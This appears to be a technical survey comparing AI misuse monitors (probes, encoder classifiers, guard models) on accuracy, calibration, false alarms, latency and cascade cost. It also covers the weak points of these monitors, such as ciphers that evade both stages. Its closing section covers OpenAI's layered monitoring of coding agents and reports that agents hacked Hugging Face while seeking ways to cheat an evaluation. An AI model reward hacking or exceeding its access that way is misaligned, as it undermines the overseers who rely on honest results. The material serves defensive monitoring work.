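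The confidence intervals are wide, and those for probes show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while those for Flash show the uncertainty from a limited number of test examples. Some test sets were also small. For example, the error rates on harmless multi-turn conversations move in steps of 1.64 points, which implies only about 61 conversations. It's therefore safer to describe the best probes as roughly comparable to Flash and Pro on this task than to rank them.

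Two details of the setup could also have affected the ranking. The team set Pro to do minimal reasoning, so its second place is weak evidence about judges that reason at length. The linear probe may also have been poorly trained. In separate tests on an open model, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier research, which is also a linear probe, reached 0.944. The team attributes the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. If the same settings hurt the Gemini version, linear probes are less weak than the 6.18% figure suggests, although better training would not fix the problem with averaging over long inputs.

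### Comparisons on public prompts

Probes look stronger in the work of Oldfield and colleagues, who trained them on Gemma 3, an open 27-billion-parameter model. The scores are F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts in the WildGuard test set.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Probe with multiplied terms | 88.50 |
| Linear probe | 86.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 86.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 83.24 |
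| o3-mini, prompted | 82.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 76.85 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 69.90 |

The linear probe, with 5,377 parameters, matched GPT-4o-mini. However, the probes had learned from WildGuard's own training set, so they had seen thousands of examples of how its annotators applied the labels. The language models had a short general policy that the researchers had not tuned much. The researchers mention both caveats and call the results preliminary. The language models were also small or old, so the table doesn't show how probes compare with the strongest judges.

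The researchers then tested the same kinds of probe on datasets with different labels. The linear probe's F1 fell to 46.27 on ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot, and to 66.27 on OpenAI's moderation data. They attribute the drop to differences in what the datasets count as harmful. For example, their probes flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat labels harmless.

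On ToxicChat, the mix of prompts explains more of the fall, because only about 7% of them are toxic. The probe caught 78.7% of the toxic ones and flagged 12.5% of the rest. At those rates, its F1 would be about 82 on a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, which leaves a much smaller gap for the labels to explain. On OpenAI's data, the probe flagged 33% of the texts labelled harmless, so different labelling standards probably mattered there.

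The widest recent comparison of guard models, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, has the same difficulty with averages. It tests 15 models, some both with and without reasoning, on 7,232 prompts from WildGuard, ToxicChat and XSTest. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, which made four of the models, but says it did the analysis independently.

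Artificial Analysis's headline figure is the equally weighted average of F1 scores on three datasets. A prompt in XSTest, which has 450, therefore counts about 11 times as much as one in ToxicChat, which has 5,083. A monitor that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 0.13 on ToxicChat but 0.62 on XSTest, because 44% of XSTest's prompts are unsafe. Averaging these scores can hide differences that matter to an operator, so Artificial Analysis sensibly also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed.

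Some models in the benchmark take a written policy, and the company wrote one general policy for all three datasets. It allows, for example, a "steamy romance scene between two consenting adults". A model that follows this policy correctly will lose points wherever a dataset's annotators were stricter. The guard model WildGuard had an advantage because its own developers made one of the tests. The benchmark helps a buyer compare guard models on prompts, but it doesn't cover responses and includes no probes or small encoders.

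### Which rankings hold across studies

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both do badly in the WildGuard comparison. Llama Guard also does badly in PwC's comparison, as does ShieldGemma on PwC's filtered test set. These rankings depend on how closely the test labels match the policy a guard learned, so they don't establish that the guards are less accurate than prompted general models. Llama Guard 3 clearly beat GPT-4 on Meta's internal test, which used the guard's own categories. ShieldGemma's developers advertise it for only four categories of harm, so a broad benchmark tests it partly on things it wasn't built to catch.

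Training on the relevant task or policy also explains several other results. The probes that beat GPT-4o-mini were trained on WildGuard's data, and the classifier that beat general judges on HarmBench was trained for that kind of task. Anthropic's trained classifiers also beat prompted judges on the policy they were trained for. The main exception is the Gemini comparison, in which Flash had a lower error than probes trained on hacking requests. That team deliberately made its test data different from its training data, which should favor a general model. Training on the relevant policy is therefore the most consistent predictor of accuracy in these studies, but the advantage may shrink when users' behavior changes.

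A model's size or sophistication is a less consistent predictor of accuracy. Flash beat Pro, GPT-4o-mini beat the reasoning model o3-mini, and the SorryBench judge, running on GPT-4o-mini, had more than twice the F1 of the Claude judge, running on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Prompts and settings also mattered, so none of these pairs isolates the effect of size, but they give buyers little reason to assume that a more expensive judge is more accurate.

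It is less clear whether encoders or LLM judges are more accurate. On PwC's test, the best judge clearly beat both encoders at the actual mix of responses, but the larger encoder nearly matched it in the calculation that assumed a half-and-half mix. The ranking of probes and prompted models reversed when the Gemini team changed its weights. None of these studies tested encoders and probes on the same responses, so they give no direct evidence of which is more accurate for monitoring output.

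The comparisons above also leave out the recent "decision models" described in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026). These products, which include OpenAI's Decisions API and Cloudflare's Clef, are promoted as a fast and inexpensive alternative to LLM judges for classification.

A company can compare monitors on its own traffic by having people label a sample of exchanges, but the sample has to be large. If 4.8% of exchanges are harmful, as in PwC's test, a random sample of 500 contains about 24 harmful ones. A measured recall of 80% would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 points would take about 250 harmful exchanges, which means labeling roughly 5,000 in total unless the company deliberately samples more of the suspicious ones.

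## False alarms, thresholds and calibration

Harmful exchanges probably make up a much smaller share of ordinary traffic than the 4.8% in PwC's test, and false alarms matter more when harmful exchanges are rarer. If a service handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with 90% recall would catch about 90 of the harmful ones.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.05% false positive rate |
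|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |
| F1 on this traffic | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| F1 on a test that is half harmful | 0.942 | 0.947 |

At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 336 hours to check the first monitor's flags and about 20 to check the second's. The two monitors would score almost the same on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges. Even the second monitor's flags are mostly wrong, and its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of them to be right.

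A guard model can have a high average F1 over several benchmarks and still raise many false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guard models on six labelled datasets and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard had one of the best average F1 scores, 84.8, while Llama Guard 3 had 78.1. But WildGuard flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3. These prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, so both rates would be lower in use.

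Some guards also flag safe responses because of the prompts before them. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with both safe and unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts raised Qwen3Guard's flag rate by 42 percentage points and WildGuard's by 31. The rate barely changed for NemoGuard, which has a separate prompt template for judging responses. An output monitor with this bias could wrongly flag polite refusals of dangerous requests, since these are also safe responses to unsafe prompts.

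### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate is fairer. The tester raises each threshold until the monitor flags no more than, say, 1% of harmless exchanges, and then measures recall.

The encoder LeanGuard led the 1-billion-parameter reasoning guard GuardReasoner by less than a point on average F1. At a 1% false positive rate, Na found a much larger gap, with recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for GuardReasoner. This is strong evidence for choosing LeanGuard over GuardReasoner, but it doesn't show that LeanGuard is good enough to use alone. On the traffic in the table, LeanGuard would catch about 45 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raise 10,000 false alarms.

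Na scored the reasoning guard by the probability of its "harmful" verdict token after it finished reasoning. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, show why such scores work badly at strict thresholds. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data. At a 1% false positive rate, the model's recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning after each token and recorded the probability it gave to "unsafe". For one harmless text, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned toward the wrong verdict. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way. False alarms therefore end up with scores as high as those of correct flags, so a stricter threshold removes both.

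Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had to spot answers that their source documents didn't support in a set of COVID-19 questions, its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the model's scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. Averaging may help safety judges too, but Chegini and colleagues tested it only on this kind of task.

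Measuring low false positive rates also takes more data than many benchmarks contain. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. To show a rate below 0.05% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no flags.

### Calibration and ranking

Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of a monitor's scores. Other decisions require scores that are accurate probabilities. If an operator considers a missed harmful exchange 99 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging and not flagging are equally good when the probability of harm is 1%, because 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1. The operator should then flag everything that scores above 1%, but only if exchanges that score 1% are harmful about 1% of the time. A monitor is well calibrated when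 its scores match observed frequencies like this.

To check calibration, a tester groups exchanges with similar scores and counts how many in each group are harmful. Here is an invented example with 1,000 exchanges:

| Average predicted probability of harm | Exchanges | Harmful | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 3 points |
| 30% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15 points |
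| 70% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 25 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |observed_b − predicted_b|

Here n_b is the number of exchanges in group b and N is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.8 percentage points. Papers on guard models usually group exchanges by the guard's confidence in its verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts.

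The monitor in the example ranks exchanges fairly well, since groups with higher scores contain a larger share of harmful exchanges, but it overstates the risk in every group. Conversely, a monitor that gave every exchange a score of 16.7%, the overall share of harmful exchanges in this example, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank them by risk.

Calibration can also fail when a monitor moves from a benchmark to real traffic. Suppose half the exchanges in a benchmark are harmful, and those the monitor scores at 90% are harmful 90% of the time. If only 100 in a million exchanges in real traffic are harmful, and the exchanges are otherwise similar, Bayes' rule gives an exchange with the same score about a 0.09% chance of being harmful.

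**Temperature scaling** is a common way to correct overconfidence. For a monitor with two possible verdicts, it replaces the original probability σ(z) with

p = σ(z / T)

where z is the raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe", and T is a single number chosen on labelled examples. If z is 4, the original probability is 98%. With T = 2, it becomes 88%. Every score moves toward 50% without changing places with any other, so AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate stay the same. Temperature scaling can make a monitor's probabilities more accurate, but it can't repair a bad ranking.

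*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) applied the method to ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier that scores text and images in one pass. Scaling reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. By contrast, 99.8% of the scores from a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust a threshold.

But good calibration didn't prevent false alarms. When ResponseGuard checked answers sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checking probably contributed. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 30 independent checks, a monitor would interrupt 26% of harmless answers. The real increase would be smaller because successive checks of the same answer overlap. An operator should still measure false alarms per answer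 rather than per check.

### How well calibrated monitors are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic study, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found poor calibration. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

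Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. On one set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr. Some of these subsets were small, but the differences give a company good reason to recheck its monitor's calibration when it changes its chatbot.

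The researchers then tried to correct the guards' calibration without retraining them. They chose a temperature on XSTest and used it on the other datasets, which lowered Llama Guard's ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. A second method, contextual calibration, measures a guard's bias on a blank input and adjusts its other scores to compensate. It needs no labels and helped most of the guards on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. Operators therefore need to test either correction on their own exchanges.

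Newer guards are still poorly calibrated. In Lek and colleagues' 2026 tests, average ECE ranged from 8.75% to 25.77%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked exchanges best, with an average AUPRC of 94.1, but had an ECE of 13.8%. Llama Guard 3 ranked them less well, with an AUPRC of 87.3, but had a lower ECE of 9.5%.

The best-calibrated guard was the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard, which is generative in the statistical sense. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in under the label "unsafe" and then under "safe". Its score is the difference between the two results. It may be better calibrated because this score draws on the whole text and not on a single verdict token, but its training data also differed from that of the other guards. The researchers compared its accuracy, but not its calibration, with that of the same model giving ordinary verdicts.

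ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare even for the same guard and dataset. For WildGuard on BeaverTails, a set of labelled responses, Liu, Huang and colleagues report 23.2% and Lek and colleagues report 12.7%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for greater robustness reduced ECE by 35–40% for Llama Guard models on that dataset, but the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%.

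Nobody appears to have compared the calibration of encoders, guard models and probes on the same exchanges. Lek and colleagues compared only guard models. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses linear probes to estimate how certain a judge should be, but its tasks are choosing preferred answers and checking correctness, and the probes read the judge's activations, not those of the model being monitored. ResponseGuard's low ECE is encouraging for single-pass classifiers, but it is weak evidence that encoders in general are better calibrated than guard models.

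### Choosing a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to fix the false positive rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they limited refusals on WildChat to 0.1%. They didn't need to know which conversations were harmful, because nearly all of them could be treated as harmless.

The four systems compared refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real traffic, so WildChat had given a cautious estimate. The final system, which combines a probe with a classifier, flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic while running in the background for a month. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for its first Constitutional Classifiers. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate can't have been much higher. It doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed, so the team also needed human attackers to test it.

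Another way to set a threshold is to fix recall and accept whatever false positive rate results. Schwarz did this with the probes that flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. When new thresholds were chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still 23% to 33%, so the old thresholds were only part of the problem.

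Holding recall fixed makes more sense when a flag only sends an exchange to a second monitor. When a flag blocks the user, the operator has to weigh false alarms against missed detections, as Google's team did with its weighted error score.

An LLM judge that returns only a written verdict has no threshold to adjust, even if it flags far too much or too little, as some judges did in PwC's test. Commercial interfaces often withhold the underlying probabilities, so *CorrectGuard* (2026), which describes a way to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right, leaves prompted models out of its calibration tests.

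Asking the judge to state its confidence from 0 to 100 is a poor substitute for using token probabilities. When Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B without reasoning, recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 10.0% and was zero on several datasets. Token probabilities gave an average of 30.6%. They attribute the difference to the coarseness of the stated numbers. If a judge gives 4% of harmless exchanges a confidence of exactly 95, for example, the operator must flag all of them or none. Running a judge ten times and counting the "unsafe" verdicts has the same drawback, since it gives only 11 possible scores.

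### What false alarms cost users

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. If biologists account for 1% of exchanges but all of the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% means the monitor wrongly flags 5% of their exchanges.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra refusals to frustrate users, but wanted more assurance that the classifiers would catch dangerous requests.

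In cybersecurity, the margin affects people who do defensive work. Anthropic lists debugging, log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as harmless uses that its classifiers should allow but may block by mistake. It also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests that could help attackers or defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Until it can verify who is asking, it intends to block a category that includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. An authorized tester loses as much work to such a refusal as to a classifier error, though Anthropic wouldn't count it as one.

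According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed that the classifiers sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above. The effect was much larger on difficult science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that with the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

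Users also could not see some of the safeguards at first. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make its restrictions on AI development work visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false alarm can do more damage than an open refusal, because a user who gets a worse answer may blame the model or trust the answer, and has no reason to rephrase the request or appeal.

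According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company later adjusted the biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests. The company kept a margin, though a smaller one, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

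## Delay, cost and the use of monitors in sequence

Encoders are much faster than guard models, but the size of the gap depends on how efficiently the operator runs each one. Jeon and colleagues timed their two encoders and Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, on 100 conversations from a public set of attempted attacks. They used a cloud machine that has eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors and rents for $22.03 an hour. The last column shows a price calculated from each model's throughput in batches of eight.

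| Monitor | Median time, one exchange at a time | Time exceeded by the slowest 1% | Exchanges per second, in batches of eight | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M encoder | 15.7 ms | 17.5 ms | 244.8 | about $25 |
| Ettin-400M encoder | 19.7 ms | 24.0 ms | 101.3 | about $60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 917 ms | 1,355 ms | 1.3 | about $4,700 |

At every batch size, the encoders' median times stayed below 20 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 4's ranged from 718 to 917.

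Some of the encoders' median times are shorter than any user's actual wait. The smaller encoder's median was 3.6 milliseconds in batches of eight, but a single exchange took 15.7 milliseconds. The lower figure appears to be the time for a whole batch divided by eight. At 245 exchanges per second, a batch of eight takes about 33 milliseconds, and every user in it waits that long. In batches of 64, the wait would be about 370 milliseconds.

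Llama Guard 4 was probably slower than it needed to be. A language model spends much of its time fetching its weights from memory when it writes a token, and one fetch can serve a whole batch of requests, so batching should raise a guard's throughput a lot. Llama Guard 4 processed 1.10 exchanges per second one at a time and only 1.31 in batches of eight, which suggests that the software gained almost nothing from batching. It also ran on a V100, which dates from 2017. In their tests of CoLaGuard, Sai and colleagues measured 111 milliseconds per query for Llama Guard 3, which has two-thirds as many parameters.

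Jeon and colleagues report that the smaller encoder had 187 times the guard's throughput, but they measured this with batches of eight. When processing one exchange at a time, the encoders were about 50 times faster. A well-run guard on current hardware would probably narrow the gap, but closing it would be hard because the smaller encoder has one-eightieth as many parameters. The encoders can also run on an ordinary processor that rents for $0.25 an hour.

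### Repeated checks on a growing answer

These timings cover a single check of a finished exchange. A monitor that checks an answer while the model writes it has to run many times, which removes much of the encoder's advantage.

A left-to-right language model can store its calculations for text it has already read, because later tokens don't change them. At the next check, it processes only the new tokens. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this storage, called prompt caching, to keep the computation for their exchange classifier manageable. An ordinary encoder has to read the whole exchange again at each check, because its attention runs in both directions and each new token can change the vectors of all earlier ones.

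The table assumes that a user sends a 2,000-token prompt, the model writes a 500-token answer, and the monitor checks after every 50 tokens. It uses the earlier estimate of two operations per parameter for each token.

| Monitor | Tokens processed in ten checks | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with 395 million parameters | 22,750 | 18 trillion |
| Guard with 4 billion parameters, with caching | 2,500 | 20 trillion |
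| Linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model | 2,500 | 0.9 billion |

The guard has ten times as many parameters as the encoder but needs only slightly more computation. If both monitors checked only the finished answer, the encoder would need a tenth of the guard's computation. Encoders therefore suit products that deliver the whole answer at once, or that check a streamed answer only a few times.

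Guards that write out their reasoning are poorly suited to streaming. In Sai and colleagues' test, GuardReasoner generated 289 tokens per query. At that rate, checking a 500-token answer ten times would produce 2,890 tokens of reasoning.

The delay from repeated checks can stay short even when the answer is long. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and the monitor checks them in batches of 50, taking 100 milliseconds per batch. Each check finishes well before the next batch is ready, so the checks delay the answer by only a tenth of a second, however long it is. But an inline monitor also has to wait a second for the first batch to fill. Smaller batches shorten that wait but require more checks. A probe avoids this tradeoff because it can score each token as the model produces it.

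### The arithmetic of a cascade

Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service. A cascade avoids most of that expense. Its average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and p the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates.

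Anthropic's first cascade used two language models. The second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third of its size and cost. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. It also shows where further savings had to come from. Halving the cost of the second stage would have saved only 0.05 units, so the team replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing and escalated about 5.5% of traffic:

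C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's cost, and the reported figures show the same ratio.

| Anthropic's system | Compute, with separate input and output classifiers as 100 |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| One exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 |

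Compute fell by a factor of about 40 from the exchange classifier to the final system. The cascade design accounts for only part of this reduction. The newer second-stage classifier, with its more efficient software pipeline, would have cut compute by a factor of three even if it had processed all the traffic. A company that adds a probe to an already efficient classifier should expect a reduction closer to 18-fold, the figure the formula gives for a 5.5% escalation rate.

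The final system also needs little computation compared with running Claude. The Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 added about 23% to the model's computation. If the baseline in the table adds about the same amount, the final system adds roughly 0.8%.

The value of p depends on the traffic as well as on the threshold. On a collection of exchanges from human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues found a setting that used a hundredth of the computation needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything, and was more robust than that classifier alone. The saving was smaller in production, either because the team chose to escalate more or because ordinary traffic triggered the probe more often than expected. If a sudden rise in suspicious traffic raised p from 5.5% to 50%, the second stage would need about nine times as much computing capacity.

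### How Anthropic combines the two scores

After the probe escalates an exchange, its score still counts toward the decision. The final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a raw score that rises with the estimated probability of harm. Suppose the system flags any exchange whose final score is above 0, and the probe gives one exchange a score of +2. If the classifier scores it −2, the final score is +0.2 and the system flags it. If the classifier scores it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange passes. The classifier can overrule the probe, but only if it is fairly confident.

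Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, their rankings of exchanges agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either monitor did alone, while averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers brought only a modest improvement. The team chose the weights for these averages on the same attacks it used to compare the systems, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well, so the exact weights don't seem to matter much.

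Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would flag about 500, based on the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured on production traffic. Fewer than one escalation in a hundred would therefore end in a flag. The probe would be useless if it blocked users by itself, but here most of its false alarms only trigger a second check.

If the second stage delayed the answer by half a second, 94.5% of exchanges would have no extra delay and the rest would have the full half second. The average over all exchanges, about 28 milliseconds, would therefore be misleading. Biologists and chemists would probably wait most often, because the probe raises false alarms on harmless science.

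### Harm that the first stage misses

The second stage never sees a harmful exchange that the first stage passes. The recall of a cascade is therefore

R = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates and r₂ is the share of those that the system then flags. However good the second stage is, R can't exceed r₁.

Jeon and colleagues recommend encoders as a first filter, but how well an encoder does this job depends heavily on its threshold. The larger encoder flagged 13.4% of responses and caught 85.4% of the harmful ones. If a second stage caught 90% of the harmful responses passed to it, total recall would be 77%. The smaller encoder would be worse as a first stage, because at its published threshold it missed 42% of the harmful responses, which would never reach the second stage. Both thresholds came from a search for the best F1, which penalizes false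 alarms that are acceptable in a cascade. An operator should set a much lower threshold for a first stage and accept the extra escalations. Anthropic set the threshold of its first cascade so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

The same figures suggest that the choice between a probe and an encoder makes little difference to a cascade's cost, because nearly all of the cost comes from the escalated exchanges. Judging by Jeon and colleagues' throughput, the larger encoder costs about 1.3% as much as Llama Guard 4. If 13.4% of exchanges were escalated to Llama Guard 4, a cascade with the encoder in front would cost 14.7% as much as running Llama Guard 4 on every exchange, compared with 13.4% for a cascade with a probe that cost nothing. A company that rents a closed model and can't read its activations could get most of the savings from an encoder, at least if it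 checks only finished answers.

A developer can also choose what the first stage detects. Anthropic's first stage is meant to detect harmful exchanges directly, while OpenAI's topical classifiers only identify the subject. A topic filter sends nearly all of a biologist's harmless work to the second stage, which raises p. But it doesn't have to judge intent, so an attacker has to hide the subject of the request, not just its purpose. Which design misses less harm probably depends on how well attackers can disguise a subject. The two companies haven't published comparable figures.

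### Sampling the traffic that nobody flagged

An operator can estimate what the first stage misses by sending a random sample of unescalated exchanges to the second stage and having people check the ones it flags. If 2 of 10,000 sampled exchanges are harmful, the operator can infer that about 0.02% of all unescalated traffic is harmful.

The method costs little but is slow when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 100 of a million daily exchanges are harmful, and the probe escalates 5.5% of the traffic. Sampling 1% of the other 945,000 exchanges adds about 9,450 checks a day, which raises the cascade's cost from 0.055 to about 0.064 units. If the sample contains no harmful exchanges, the unescalated traffic could still contain up to about 300 at the 95% confidence level. There are only 100 in total, so one day's sample can't rule out that the probe missed them all. Showing that the probe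 misses no more than ten a day would take about 280,000 checks that find no harmful exchanges, or about a month of sampling.

Sampling unevenly can help. Suppose 50,000 of the unescalated exchanges score just below the threshold. The operator could check 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, for about the same number of checks. A harmful exchange from the first group then counts as 10, since nine others like it probably went unchecked, and one from the second group counts as 200:

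estimated misses = Σᵢ 1/πᵢ

Here i runs over the harmful exchanges in the sample, and πᵢ is the probability that exchange i was selected. This gives a more precise estimate if most of the missed harmful exchanges score near the threshold. It helps less with attacks that completely evade the first stage, because those may score as low as harmless exchanges.

Any such estimate is also too low if both stages miss the same kinds of harmful exchange. For example, if neither stage can decode a new cipher, a sampled harmful exchange that uses it passes both, and the operator counts it as harmless. Sending a few sampled exchanges to human reviewers, regardless of score, would reveal some of these cases, but reviewers can read far fewer exchanges than a classifier can process.

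### Google's cascade with two thresholds

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can't flag an exchange without consulting the classifier. Kramár and colleagues tested a design in which the probe settles the clear cases in both directions. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
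- If the score falls between them, a prompted Gemini model decides.

The team chose each threshold separately. A simpler version uses a band of equal width on each side of the probe's usual threshold, but it does not account for the different consequences of a false alarm and a missed attack.

A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The cascade did best when it consulted Flash about 8% of the time. Consulting Flash more often made it less accurate, so on this test the probe must have handled the clearest cases better than Flash. This is a stronger argument for a cascade than cost alone, because it suggests that even an operator with an unlimited budget should leave some decisions to the probe.

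The two figures don't fit the simple cost formula. If Flash reads 8% of prompts and the probe is free, the cascade should cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone. The one-fiftieth figure may be for a setting that uses Flash less often, or the prompts Flash received may have been shorter than average. Shorter prompts would lower the cost considerably in a test where some prompts had almost a million tokens. A company with mostly short prompts therefore can't count on a 50-fold saving.

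The claim about accuracy is also uncertain. Most of the settings had overlapping confidence intervals, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about how the settings rank. They also identified the best settings using the test data, which tends to make a cascade look slightly better than it would on new prompts. Google has deployed probes against misuse in Gemini products, but these cascade results come from test sets.

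Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the team's cost estimates left out Pro's reasoning. Pro might have done better with more reasoning, but the result is still a reason to test a cheaper second stage before paying for the most capable one.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses a longer sequence to monitor AI agents that work inside the company. In March 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described an earlier version built with the GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It reviewed each completed session, including the agent's internal reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. A system like this can detect that an agent broke the rules but can't stop it partway through.

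By October OpenAI had divided the work into layers, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from 0 to 3. Activation probes form Layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human responders come last. OpenAI wants the responders to be able to intervene before an incident escalates. This is a reason to start with probes, which can produce a score while the monitored agent is still working.

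Goodfire similarly says that its probes for detecting cheating allow "efficient, real-time detection of reward hacking at scale". This is the company's claim about its own method. It is plausible because a probe needs very little arithmetic, but the total cost also includes investigating whatever the probe flags.

Investigation can be expensive. In July 2026, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The independent evaluator METR later used AI to help examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on access to the models that did the analysis. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went toward analyzing other files the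 agents had left behind.

A company could never afford to examine every session this way, but a sequence of layers can make such work affordable for a few of them. With four layers, the cost formula becomes

C = c₀ + p₁c₁ + p₁p₂c₂ + p₁p₂p₃c₃

where c₀ to c₃ are the costs of the layers and p₁ to p₃ are the shares that reach each next layer. Suppose the probes are free, the reviewer costs 1 unit, the investigative agent 50 and the full investigation 5,000. If 5% of sessions reach the reviewer, 2% of those reach the agent and 1% of those get a full investigation, each of the three later layers adds 0.05 units. The total is 0.15, less than a sixth of the cost of running the reviewer on every session. These numbers are invented, but they show how a layer can cost thousands of times as much per case and still take up only a third of the budget.

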